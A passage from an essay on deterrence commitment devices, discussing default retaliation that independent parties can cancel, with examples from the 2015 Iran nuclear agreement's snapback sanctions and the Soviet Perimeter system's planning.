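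A less drastic method is to make retaliation the default and make it difficult but possible to stop. Patell and Guest point to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a participant reported a serious breach to the UN Security Council, sanctions would return automatically unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. To judge whether sanctions would return after such a report, other countries only had to predict whether the Council would pass that resolution.

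A claimant could similarly let a strike go ahead unless three independent parties all cancel it before a deadline. If each has a 50% chance of cancelling after a real attack, and they decide independently, all three will cancel 12.5% of the time, so the probability of retaliation is 87.5%, provided nothing else fails. If each has a 99% chance of cancelling after an obvious false alarm, they will stop the strike about 97% of the time. Their decisions may not be independent, though, because all three could want to avoid a war.

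The planners of Perimeter considered a simpler version. According to The Insider, once someone had activated the system, its command missiles would have launched unless an order to stop arrived within a set time. The planners abandoned the idea because they feared nobody would be able to stop the process.
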